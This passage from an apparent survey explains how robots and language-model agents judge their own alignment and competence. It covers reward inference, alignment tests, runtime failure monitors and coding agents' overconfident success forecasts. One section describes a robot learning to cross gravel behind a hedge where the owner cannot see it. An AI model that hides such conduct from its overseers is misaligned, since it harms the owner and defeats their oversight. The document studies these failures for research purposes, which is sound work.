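The mistake does no harm on these two routes, because the long route is the right choice. But suppose the robot then works at another entrance, where it can cross either gravel or carpet. The two routes are equally long, and each loses 2 points before any penalty for the surface. The robot expects to lose 12 points on the gravel and 2 on the carpet, so it takes the carpet. The real losses are 3 points on the gravel and 11 on the carpet, so the person loses 8 more points on every trip than if the robot had crossed the gravel.

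The robot's regret bound for crossing the carpet is zero. The carpet route looks better whether $r$ is 1, 3 or 10, so the robot has no regret under any candidate reward function. A higher confidence level or more posterior samples would not change the bound, because the candidates all share an error, as reward models in an ensemble can.

### Treating a careless demonstrator as an expert

A robot can have the right features and still misread the demonstrations if it assumes the wrong $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably the person picks the better action. Brown and Niekum tested this in their random grids, using a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. With $\beta$ set to 50, the 95% value-at-risk bounds were often below the true regret. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the bound based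 on feature counts. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so a robot using a value in that range could easily be overconfident about an ordinary teacher.

This follows from the softmax model. The robot in these grids can move in four directions, so a demonstrator who acts at random a fifth of the time makes any particular wrong move 5% of the time, however bad it is. Under the model with $\beta = 50$, the odds of a move 0.2 points worse than the best one are about 1 to 22,000. One such slip is strong evidence against the true reward function, and the posterior shifts towards reward functions under which the slip was a sensible move. With $\beta = 5$, the odds are about 1 to 2.7, so a slip has much less influence.

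No value of $\beta$ fits this demonstrator exactly, because the softmax model predicts that people make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. Setting $\beta$ too low is safer than setting it too high. It loosens the bounds, so the robot asks for demonstrations it doesn't need. Brown and Niekum leave the choice of $\beta$ for a particular person and task to future work. They mention a method that learns $\beta$ from many demonstrations of differing quality, but a robot with only a handful could not rely on it.

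Trinh and colleagues ran a small test of their stopping rule, varying the share of suboptimal demonstrations. The robot's false positive rate, or how often it stopped although its regret was above the limit, stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and its overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations it requested showed no clear trend, so it did not compensate for worse demonstrations by asking for more.

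These results look better than Brown and Niekum's partly because the two experiments measured different things. If the limit is 0.3 and the true regret is 0.2, a bound of 0.1 is wrong, but the decision to stop is still right. The participants in Trinh and colleagues' user study made mistakes at a rate within the range that the rule tolerated. In the gridworld, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal, and in the driving task the average was 8%, even though they had written the driving reward function themselves. However, we can learn little about the least careful teacher from an average over 11 people, and real mistakes may be less random than simulated ones.

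In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that treats a person's orders as evidence of what the person wants. The robot may disobey an order if it infers that another action would serve the person better. They prove that when each decision is independent of the last, a robot that acts on the single most likely set of reward weights takes the same actions whatever $\beta$ it assumes. Halving $\beta$ only doubles the estimated weights, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

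A wrong $\beta$ can mislead a robot that uses the full posterior, because $\beta$ determines how much the orders count against the prior. A robot that uses a single estimate is protected from this error, but it cannot assess its own regret. A wrong $\beta$ can therefore distort a robot's self-assessment even in tasks where it would not have affected the robot's behaviour.

### Too few features or too many

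Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that had fewer or more features than the person's real preferences. They measured how much more reward each robot earned than one that obeyed every order. The simulated person sometimes gave poor orders, so a robot with the right features gained by occasionally disobeying. A robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, and those robots still eventually reached the maximum possible gain.

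Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to give a robot too many features than too few. This would have helped in the carpet example, because a robot with a carpet feature would have kept two possible explanations for the detour, the gravel and the carpet. At the second entrance, it would have found that crossing either surface might lead to large regret, and it could have asked for a demonstration there.

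Adding features to the robot's model lets more reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so the robot needs more teaching to tell them apart. Designers also cannot list everything a person might care about. Bobu and colleagues note that even complex models may leave something out, and that a robot that keeps revising its features to fit the data may overfit to the most recent data.

### Feedback from someone who saw only part of what happened

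The methods described so far also assume that the person knows what the robot did. Bobu and colleagues explicitly assume that, in their setting, the person has all the necessary information about the robot's controls before responding. People who judge finished work often know much less.

Suppose the owner in the garden example would deduct 5 points for each step on gravel, but a hedge hides the ground. From the window, the owner can see only that one run took 10 steps and another took 16, and so prefers the shorter run. The robot crossed gravel on that run and assumes the owner saw it do so.

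If the robot initially assigned a 30% probability to the penalty being 5, the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$ reduces that probability to roughly one in 60 billion, because an owner who had seen the gravel and minded it that much would almost never have preferred this run. After a single comparison, the robot is practically certain that gravel is harmless. It would calculate almost no regret for crossing, although each crossing leaves the owner 24 points worse off than using the path.

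The robot could avoid this error by scoring each run as the owner saw it. The two runs would then score −10 and −16 whether or not the owner minds gravel, so the owner's preference would leave the probability at 30%. To do this, the robot would need a model of what the owner can see. If the owner suspects that a fast run must have crossed the gravel, the robot would also need a model of what the owner believes about the hidden part.

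A robot can also learn to hide damage if the owner sees only some of the gravel and so objects to crossings there but not to those behind the hedge. If the robot has a feature for whether the owner can see a crossing, the reward function that best fits the feedback penalises crossing gravel only in view of the window. The best policy for that reward function is to cross behind the hedge, and the robot would again calculate zero regret.

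### Checking whether any reward explains the feedback

An agent can look for some of these errors by testing how well its best explanation fits the person's choices. If those choices are unlikely under every reward function the agent can represent, its model is probably missing something.

Milli and colleagues' robot runs such a check during a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order $o_i$, it finds the weights $\hat{w}_i$ that are most likely given that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those weights. Over $B$ orders, the share that pass is

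$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_a \hat{w}_i \cdot \phi_i(a) = o_i\big\}$$

where $\phi_i(a)$ lists the features of action $a$ in the situation where the person gave the order, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

An order passes the check if some set of weights makes it the best choice. Suppose three equally long routes cross zero, three and six steps of gravel. The first is best if the owner dislikes gravel, and the third is best if they like it. No weight on gravel makes the middle route the single best choice, so an owner who orders the robot to take it probably cares about something else. If the share of orders that pass is well below 1, the robot concludes that it lacks features and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

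The check considers each order separately, so it can't detect orders that make sense individually but conflict with each other. It also would not have detected the carpet, because with only two routes, some gravel penalty can explain either choice. Milli and colleagues add that the check relies on a property of robots that use the single most likely weights, and that it is unclear what a robot using the full posterior could check instead.

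Bobu and colleagues' check is designed for a Bayesian robot and combines evidence from several demonstrations. The robot treats $\beta$ as unknown and infers it together with the weights:

$$P(w, \beta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w, \beta)\,P(w, \beta)$$

If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every set of weights, the person's behaviour looks close to random under all of them, and the robot can either stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. The weights must have a fixed scale, as with the regret bound.

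The carpet example shows how this check could succeed. Suppose the person demonstrates the long route five times where there is a carpet, and the short route five times at a similar place with gravel but no carpet. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the robot becomes 99.9% certain that $r = 3$. Under that penalty, the person has only a 27% chance of taking the long route at either place, although they always took it at the first and never at the second. If the robot also infers $\beta$, the best-fitting value is 0 under all three penalties, which is a clear warning.

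Bobu and colleagues tried the method with 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ and the correct weights. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature. $\beta$ was low for every set of weights, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered it further.

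The method also works for corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot estimates $\beta$ from how efficiently the push changed the features it knows about. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests another purpose. In a study with 12 participants, one version of the robot learned from every correction, and the other learned less from those it could not explain. The second version had significantly lower regret when the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting ($p = 0.001$), and the two versions did not differ significantly when it had the feature.

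In these tasks, the robot avoided learning something false but did not learn what the person wanted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) calls the approach a first step, because an ideal robot would also identify the missing feature and add it to its model. A robot with a regret-based stopping rule would have the same difficulty. A low $\beta$ keeps the posterior close to the prior, so the regret bound would probably stay high and the robot would keep asking for demonstrations. That is safer than stopping early, but no number of demonstrations would be enough until someone added the feature.

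### Errors that still fit the model

These checks catch an error only when the feedback fits the robot's model badly. In the original carpet example, $r = 10$ predicts every demonstration almost perfectly, so the robot would infer a high $\beta$. The owner behind the hedge also gives consistent feedback, which a robot can explain by assuming gravel is harmless.

Bobu and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some demonstrations also happened to stay well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that people were protecting it. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low $\beta$. With all 12 demonstrations combined, $\beta$ was lower than in the real laptop task, but the robot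 still slightly favoured the laptop explanation.

The check can also raise a false alarm. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the trajectory the robot rated best dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration did not clearly identify it, whereas all 12 together did, with a reasonably high $\beta$.

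A low $\beta$ may therefore mean a missing feature, a clumsy teacher or a feature that measures something slightly different from what people have in mind. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating a person's reliability before the demonstrations begin, to set $\beta$. That estimate could also help separate these explanations. If someone is reliable on a practice task with a known objective but seems erratic on the real one, a missing feature becomes more likely.

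Adding features makes the check less sensitive, because a richer set of reward functions can explain almost any single demonstration. According to Bobu and colleagues, the robot then needs much more feedback, enough that no single hypothesis can explain all of it. The feedback also has to be varied. Another hundred demonstrations on the carpeted route would not help the robot, but a few on gravel without carpet would.

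### A test set by someone who knows the objective

An outside tester who knows the objective can look for these errors directly. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues compare the idea to a driving test: a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot. If $R$ is the person's reward function and $\pi'$ the robot's policy, the robot is $\epsilon$-aligned when

$$V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

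Exact alignment means $\epsilon = 0$. It is stricter than demonstration sufficiency, which only limits the average regret over the starting states, and it uses the person's actual reward function instead of the robot's posterior. A good test uses as few questions as possible while limiting how often misaligned robots pass and aligned ones fail.

The tester builds an exact test as follows:

1. Find the best policy for the person's reward function.
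2. In each state, pair every optimal action $a$ with every worse action $b$. For each pair, calculate the expected feature totals that follow from each action, $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ and $\Phi^{(s,b)}$.
3. Require the robot's weights $w'$ to favour the optimal action: $w' \cdot (\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}) > 0$.
4. Remove every condition that already follows from the others.

Brown and colleagues prove that any robot is exactly aligned if its weights satisfy the remaining conditions and it acts optimally for its own reward function. The tester has to plan only once and can then check any number of robots with simple arithmetic. If a robot can't report its weights, the tester can work them out from its rewards in at most $k$ states, where $k$ is the number of features. The tester can also ask which of two runs the robot prefers. In the grid with water, the answers to the two questions showed that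 the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white cells, and would rather cross white cells than water.

Passing the test proves that a robot is aligned, but failing it doesn't prove that the robot is misaligned. Suppose a person is equally happy with two actions and dislikes a third. A robot that ranks the disliked action between the other two will always choose its favourite, which suits the person, but it fails the test because it doesn't rank both good actions above the bad one.

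The proof requires the robot's reward to be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. A robot that lacks a feature still meets this requirement, because it behaves as if the weight on that feature were zero. In the carpet example, the tester could expose the error by asking the robot to choose between equal stretches of gravel and carpet. The problem is more serious if the robot's reward depends on a feature the tester left out, because the proof no longer applies and the robot could pass the test while misaligned.

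Brown and colleagues defend the assumption of shared features partly by citing Bobu and colleagues' work, which lets a robot detect input it can't explain and ask about the missing feature. That defence doesn't cover correlated features, because the robot can then explain the input wrongly with high confidence. Brown and colleagues also argue that a test based on approximately correct features can still be useful.

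Exact alignment still cannot be verified for a black-box policy. A robot that chooses correctly 99% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions about that state without a mistake. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the states for tests in which the tester can only ask the robot for actions. Asking wherever the best action is much better than the average one produced many redundant questions. Asking only in the states that the conditions left after step 4 came from gave shorter tests, but let more misaligned robots pass than the third method, which asked for the robot's action at each step of a few highly informative runs. The third method was the most accurate, and its accuracy was nearly perfect.

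A test in one environment gives little information about others, but an idealised tester could overcome this too. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify $\epsilon$-alignment across every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete optimal policy in it. The proof uses the fact that if two reward functions differ by at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every state, a policy optimal for one loses at most $\epsilon$ under the other. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a permitted loss $\epsilon$ of 1 point, it is enough for the rewards to agree to within 0.05.

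The exact tests require people to write down their reward function. For people who can't, Brown and colleagues build the test from comparisons between pairs of runs. In the simulated driving task, one of the tests with perfect accuracy needed six questions, selected from 100 comparisons the simulated person had made. Comparisons beyond the first 50 improved accuracy very little.

When real people provide the comparisons, the software that builds the test has to infer a posterior over rewards from them. It therefore depends on the same kinds of assumptions as a robot that assesses itself, including which features matter and how reliably people choose. This may partly explain why the pilot test built from real preferences was less accurate. If a person judged runs without seeing everything that happened, the test would also fail to account for what they missed.

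## How robots estimate their own competence during planning and execution

The methods described so far estimate whether a robot's behaviour suits what a person wants. Many robotics researchers study the narrower question of competence, which is whether a robot can carry out a task that someone has already specified. A robot can be competent even if it has misinterpreted what its owner wants. Competence is easier to assess because the robot has been given the standard it must meet and can compare its predictions with what happens.

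In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues present their framework for estimating a robot's competence, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). It is mainly for robots that plan with a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a task that lists its states, the available actions, their likely effects and the rewards. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who knows little about the truck's software has to decide whether to let it set off.

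The framework gives the robot five scores instead of one, because a delivery can fail for several unrelated reasons:

| Factor | What the robot assesses | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results of its plan are good enough | Working algorithm |
| Solver quality | Whether its planning method is good enough for this task | Working algorithm |
| Model quality | Whether its predictions match what it observes | Statistical tests for simple models, an open problem for complex ones |
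| Alignment quality | Whether its description of the task matches what the user wants | Definition only |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest | Definition only |

### Scoring the likely outcomes

For outcome assessment, the robot needs a policy, a model in which to simulate it, and a standard $z^*$, the lowest result the evaluator would accept. It simulates the task many times and records a result $z$ for each run, such as the total reward. It then calculates two averages over all the runs. $U$ is the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. $L$ is the average amount by which they fall short, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

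$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that gains and shortfalls balance. Suppose the standard is 0 and the robot is equally likely to get a result of −5 or 25. Then $U = 12.5$ and $L = 2.5$, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67. Comparing only the chances of success and failure would make this plan look neutral, because it ignores how much larger the gain is than the loss.

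In the simplest version of the doughnut task, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 if it reaches its destination. To meet a standard of 0, it must therefore arrive uncaught within about ten steps. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, so the score was negative. Because the truck was already following the best possible policy, the low score reflected a hard task rather than a poor plan.

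Plans with different risks can get the same score. A plan with a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 33 scores 0.5, as does a plan with a 10% chance of gaining 27 points and a 90% chance of losing 1. The formula also gives a score of 1 whenever no simulated run falls below the standard, even if every run exceeds it only slightly, so a score of 1 does not justify the paper's interpretation that the robot is certain to far exceed the standard.

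### Scoring the planner

Planning methods for large tasks take short cuts, so a robot may do badly because its planner searched too little. Ideally the robot would compare its plan with the best possible one, but if it had that plan it would use it. For solver quality, it compares its own planner with a *trusted planner*, which can be far slower and does not have to be perfect. The method has four steps:

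1. Engineers run the trusted planner on many training tasks and record the rewards it earns in simulation.
2. They train a *surrogate model* to predict the average and spread of those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections.
3. When the robot receives a new task, it plans with its own planner and simulates the result.
4. It compares its simulated rewards with the surrogate's prediction, taking into account how much the two distributions overlap and how large the difference between their averages is relative to the range of rewards in training.

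The score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means that the robot's planner is about as good as the trusted one, and lower scores mean that it is worse. In one example from the paper, the robot's planner earns a lower average reward than the trusted planner and its results vary more. If rewards in training spanned 5 points, the score is 0.667. If they spanned 0.5 points, the same gap is more serious and the score falls to 0.215, and with a span of 0.05 points it is 0.002. (The paper's printed formula has a sign error that would put the weaker planner above 1, but these values fit its description of the score.)

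The researchers tested the score with planners that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead all scored between 0.99 and 1.01 against a trusted planner that looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, a planner that looked seven ahead scored only 0.37 and one that looked ten ahead scored 0.43. A truck that had performed well on the small network could therefore use the score to detect, before setting off, that its planner was inadequate for the larger one.

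Looking further ahead did not always improve the score. On the larger network, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83. The researchers suggest that planners that looked a moderate number of moves ahead detected enough danger to delay acting, which lost them points.

### How the scores depend on each other

To assess its model, a robot compares the states and rewards it encountered with those the model predicted, and a poor match lowers the model's score. This requires records of the robot's own experience, which a truck on its first trip through a new town doesn't have. The robot can also draw on broader past experience, including what other robots have learned. If high fuel prices led a gang to ambush trucks instead of chasing them, another company's trucks might encounter this change first.

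A low score on one factor can make another misleading. In one simulation, the researchers stopped the planner before it had settled on a good policy. Every run ended below the standard, so the outcome score was −1. This prediction was accurate, but on its own it would have suggested that the town was impassable, when the problem was the planner. The outcome score is informative about the task only if solver quality is high, but solver quality does not depend on the outcome score. Both depend on the model because the robot calculates them from simulations.

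Researchers can test whether a robot's confidence is accurate using the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. A robot that predicts a 10% chance of success and succeeds 10% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09. One that predicts 50% and succeeds half the time has a worse score, 0.25, even though it is much better at the task.

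### Alignment quality, the unfinished factor

Alignment quality is the factor most closely related to the intended objective. It consists of *correctness*, which is whether the robot's preferences between states and actions match the user's, and *coverage*, which is whether the task description includes everything relevant to what the user wants.

The other scores cannot make up for a missing alignment score. Suppose the owner of the gravel robot would accept any delivery worth at least −20 points. The robot believes that gravel carries no penalty, so it values each crossing at −10. No run falls below the owner's standard, so the robot's outcome score is 1, the highest possible. If the owner's real penalty is 5 points per step on gravel, each crossing is worth −40 and the same formula gives −1, the lowest possible score, although the robot would move in the same way. Solver quality would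 not reveal the fault either, because the trusted planner optimizes the same reward function.

The evaluator can choose outcomes that are not in the robot's reward function. A score based on the number of steps on gravel would reveal the fault at once, provided that the robot's model recorded where the gravel was. But an owner who thought to ask for this score would already have identified the missing part of the objective.

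To assess correctness, *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* suggests adapting existing tests of whether a reward function matches a person's. The tests require the user's true preferences, but a posterior over reward functions could partly replace those preferences. The gravel robot can draw a reward function for each simulated run, using the earlier probabilities of 70% for no penalty and 30% for a penalty of 5 points. Crossing then exceeds the standard by 10 points in 70% of runs and misses it by 20 points in the rest. $U$ is 7, $L$ is 6 and the outcome score drops to 0.08, while the paved route, worth −16 every time, scores 1. This calculation is not part of FaMSeC, but it uses the same formula, and the robot could treat the low score as a warning about its plan.

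The calculation works only if the robot has a feature for gravel, which is a matter of coverage. There is still no working measure of coverage, but the researchers say a good one should rise when a relevant state is added to the description and fall when one is removed. It should also give the same result for all descriptions that are equivalent for the task, of which there are infinitely many. They speculate that language models could help by asking users about their goals, or that neural networks could compare a task description with one already known to be adequate, but neither idea has become an algorithm. A robot may therefore score near the maximum on every measure that does work and still have the carpet problem from the previous section.

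### Tracking the assumptions behind a robot's decisions

A robot's software works well only while certain assumptions hold, for example that the camera image is clear and the wheels drive straight. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have the robot track whether these assumptions hold and use that record to predict whether it will finish its task on time.

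The designers first list the assumptions behind each part of the software and write an *alignment checker* for as many of them as they can. They add a few *progress checkers*, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered. Together the checkers produce a list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at each moment. The robot predicts its total time as

$$\hat{T} = t + \eta\, C_t$$

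where $t$ is the time elapsed, $C_t$ is the time the rest of the plan should take if every assumption holds, and $\eta$ is a correction for the conditions. To estimate $\eta$, the robot finds the moments in past runs when its checkers gave the most similar readings, and looks up how much longer than planned the remainder of those runs took.

Suppose a robot has 100 seconds for a task, has used 40 and should need another 30. The three most similar past moments have corrections of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5, weighted by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the remaining 30 seconds by each correction and adding the 40 already used gives predicted total times of 76, 85 and 115 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the robot estimates its chance of success as 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

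### Three tasks and six sudden changes

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- A simulated robot had to drive to its charger through a maze. The researchers varied its camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and tendency to drift. They used 82 runs in two mazes for training and 82 runs in two others for testing.
- A simulated robot in a grid planned its route for a world that could differ from the real one in its walls, available actions, rewards or chance of slipping. The training worlds had at most one such difference and the test worlds had two.
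- A real Sawyer robot arm had five minutes to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. There were 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and in two thirds of each the researchers altered the camera settings.

In the driving task, runs with more violated assumptions per unit of time took longer to complete, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. By halfway through the permitted time, the method separated successes from failures well in all three tasks. It did so much earlier in the driving and block tasks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene, than in the grid, where the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings.

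Cao and colleagues compared predictions that used alignment checkers alone, progress checkers alone, and both together. Predictions that used alignment checkers were clearly better early in a run, because a robot can notice a noisy camera before it falls behind. They also suggest that their method generalises better than two earlier ones, but they did not run those methods on the same tasks.

The researchers then tested six scenarios in which conditions changed partway through a run. When they added camera noise after 60 seconds of driving, the alignment checkers lowered the prediction at once, while the progress checkers reacted slowly because the robot had started well. The reverse happened when they removed the noise.

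Other changes exposed failures. The researchers damaged the driving robot's wheels so badly that it went in circles, with a drift more than twice as severe as any in training. The robot detected the violations but kept predicting success for a long time because no past run resembled its situation. In another trial, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, so the alignment checkers, used alone, predicted success throughout. The progress checkers detected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. Combining both types is safer because slow progress can reveal a problem nobody anticipated.

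Listing and checking assumptions takes a lot of work. The driving robot's own software had about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment needed over 2,700 more. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* raises this objection to checking assumptions one by one, and adds that designers cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. In the driving task, at least, the checkers for the sensors alone were enough to predict success and failure well once a tenth of the run was complete.

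One of the driving robot's assumptions was that it could drive equally easily over all open ground. A checker for this assumption would alert the gravel robot if gravel slowed its wheels. If the robot crossed the gravel easily, the checker would detect no problem, even if the owner objected.

In the grid task, a checker could detect that the robot was planning for the wrong rewards, because the simulated world gave the robot a sensor that reported the reward after each move and was right 99% of the time. A robot that learns from people has no such sensor. Success in all three tasks also meant meeting limits the researchers had set in advance, such as a time limit or a maximum number of collisions.

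### Detecting failure in learned policies

Programmers can list the assumptions behind a mapper or route planner they wrote, but this is much harder for a neural network that has learned to control a robot from demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that observes such a policy from outside. Unlike assumption tracking, which was trained on runs with deliberate faults, Sentinel needs no examples of failure or task-specific supervision.

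The monitor combines two detectors. The first, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour. The policies it monitors plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again. If a policy plans eight actions and replans after four, the last four actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one. STAC measures the statistical distance between the two plans where they overlap. A large distance suggests that the policy keeps changing its plan, and the monitor raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold.

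A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by pushing steadily at the wrong side of a box. The other detector therefore uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to judge whether the task is progressing. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated robots that pushed a T-shaped block, covered an object and closed a box, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair. The box task included failures of both kinds.

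The dissertation also describes how a robot can estimate its competence before it begins a task that requires several learned skills in a row. The robot multiplies the learned value estimates of the individual skills to approximate the chance that the whole sequence will succeed. Three skills rated at 0.9 each would give about 0.73. The robot can then choose the sequence with the highest estimate and avoid one in which an early skill leaves an object where a later skill can't reach it.

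The gravel robot would probably pass all of these checks. Its successive plans agree with one another, it gets steadily closer to the door, and each of its skills works. The vision-language model might flag the route as a problem, but probably only if someone had mentioned the gravel in its instructions.

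## How well language-model agents predict their own success

The robots in the previous section estimated their competence from simulations, past runs or checks that engineers had written. People can ask a language model for its percentage chance of success. Most of the research uses coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit programs and run commands. Researchers can check an agent's prediction by testing the finished program. The tests define success, so an agent can predict its results accurately and still miss something the user wanted that the tests don't check.

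### Asking before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity an agent has to estimate as

$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid I)$$

where $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ the task and $I$ the information available at the time. One copy of the model does the work and another copy estimates the chance of success. Because both have the same abilities, the researchers can study how the estimate changes with the information. They ask at three points:

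1. Before the work starts, the estimator reads the task and the existing code but cannot run or change anything. An engineer could use this estimate to decide which tasks to delegate.
2. During the work, the estimator sees what the agent has done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A falling estimate could be a reason to stop or call a person.
3. After the work, the estimator sees the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code) and judges whether it solves the problem. An engineer could use this estimate to decide which patches to check by hand.

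An agent cannot estimate its chance of success just by judging each step separately. An agent that is 95% sure of each of 20 steps has only a 36% chance of success if the steps are independent and any error is fatal. But agents can often recover from errors, and an early misunderstanding can make all the later steps wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines calibration for whole runs. For example, of the runs given a 70% estimate at a particular checkpoint, 70% should eventually succeed, and this must hold at each checkpoint separately.

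### Why calibration and discrimination need separate tests

Suppose an agent completes 35 of 100 tasks. If it predicts a 35% chance of success on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help anyone decide which results to check. If it instead predicts 90% for the 35 tasks it completes and 80% for the other 65, its discrimination is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but it expects more than 83 successes. A user who accepted every result with a prediction above 75% would accept all 100, including the 65 failures.

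A common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The ECE is 0 for the agent that always predicts 35% and about 0.56 for the one that predicts 80% or 90%.

With enough past results, engineers can correct poor calibration by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate that usually goes with it. This doesn't improve discrimination if the tasks stay in the same order when ranked by confidence.

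Average predictions can also be right by coincidence. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked two coding agents to forecast how long they would take to rebuild various programs, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Neither agent's forecasts varied much with the length of the task. By the paper's fitted curves, when a task took twice as long, Opus's forecast was only about 18% longer and GPT-5.5's 14% longer. Opus's average was more accurate because its usual working time happened to be close to the forecast it gave for most tasks.

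### Predictions on 100 software tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that take an average of 107 changed lines across about four files to solve. They tested three models from late 2025:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
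|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success rates at least twice their actual rates. Gemini's average prediction before starting a task was 99%, so its predictions could hardly differ between easier and harder tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%.

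The models were also poor at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Predictions made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the later estimator had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how difficult the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent might not know the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimator raised this to 82%, but the patch failed.

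The study is too small to establish that earlier predictions are better. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The intervals are wide because each model completed only 22 to 35 tasks. Chance could explain the differences in AUROC, although the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

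An agent's estimates during a task can become better calibrated without becoming better at separating successes from failures. Claude's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point, much closer to its real success rate of 27%, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period. By the three-quarter point its average prediction was 17%, which was too low. Its confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed, so a user who stopped runs because Claude's confidence was dropping would have stopped runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed. Gemini was the exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

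Bias towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 percentage points and Gemini by 19. Both models overestimated the success of both sets of patches.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the reviewer to search the patch for bugs, unusual cases and gaps and report them before estimating its chance of success, rather than judge whether it was correct. In one task, the patch was supposed to make a book-search website return an extra identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer found that the patch added the identifier to the list of data to fetch, and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated 25%.

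Across the 100 tasks, the search for bugs reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

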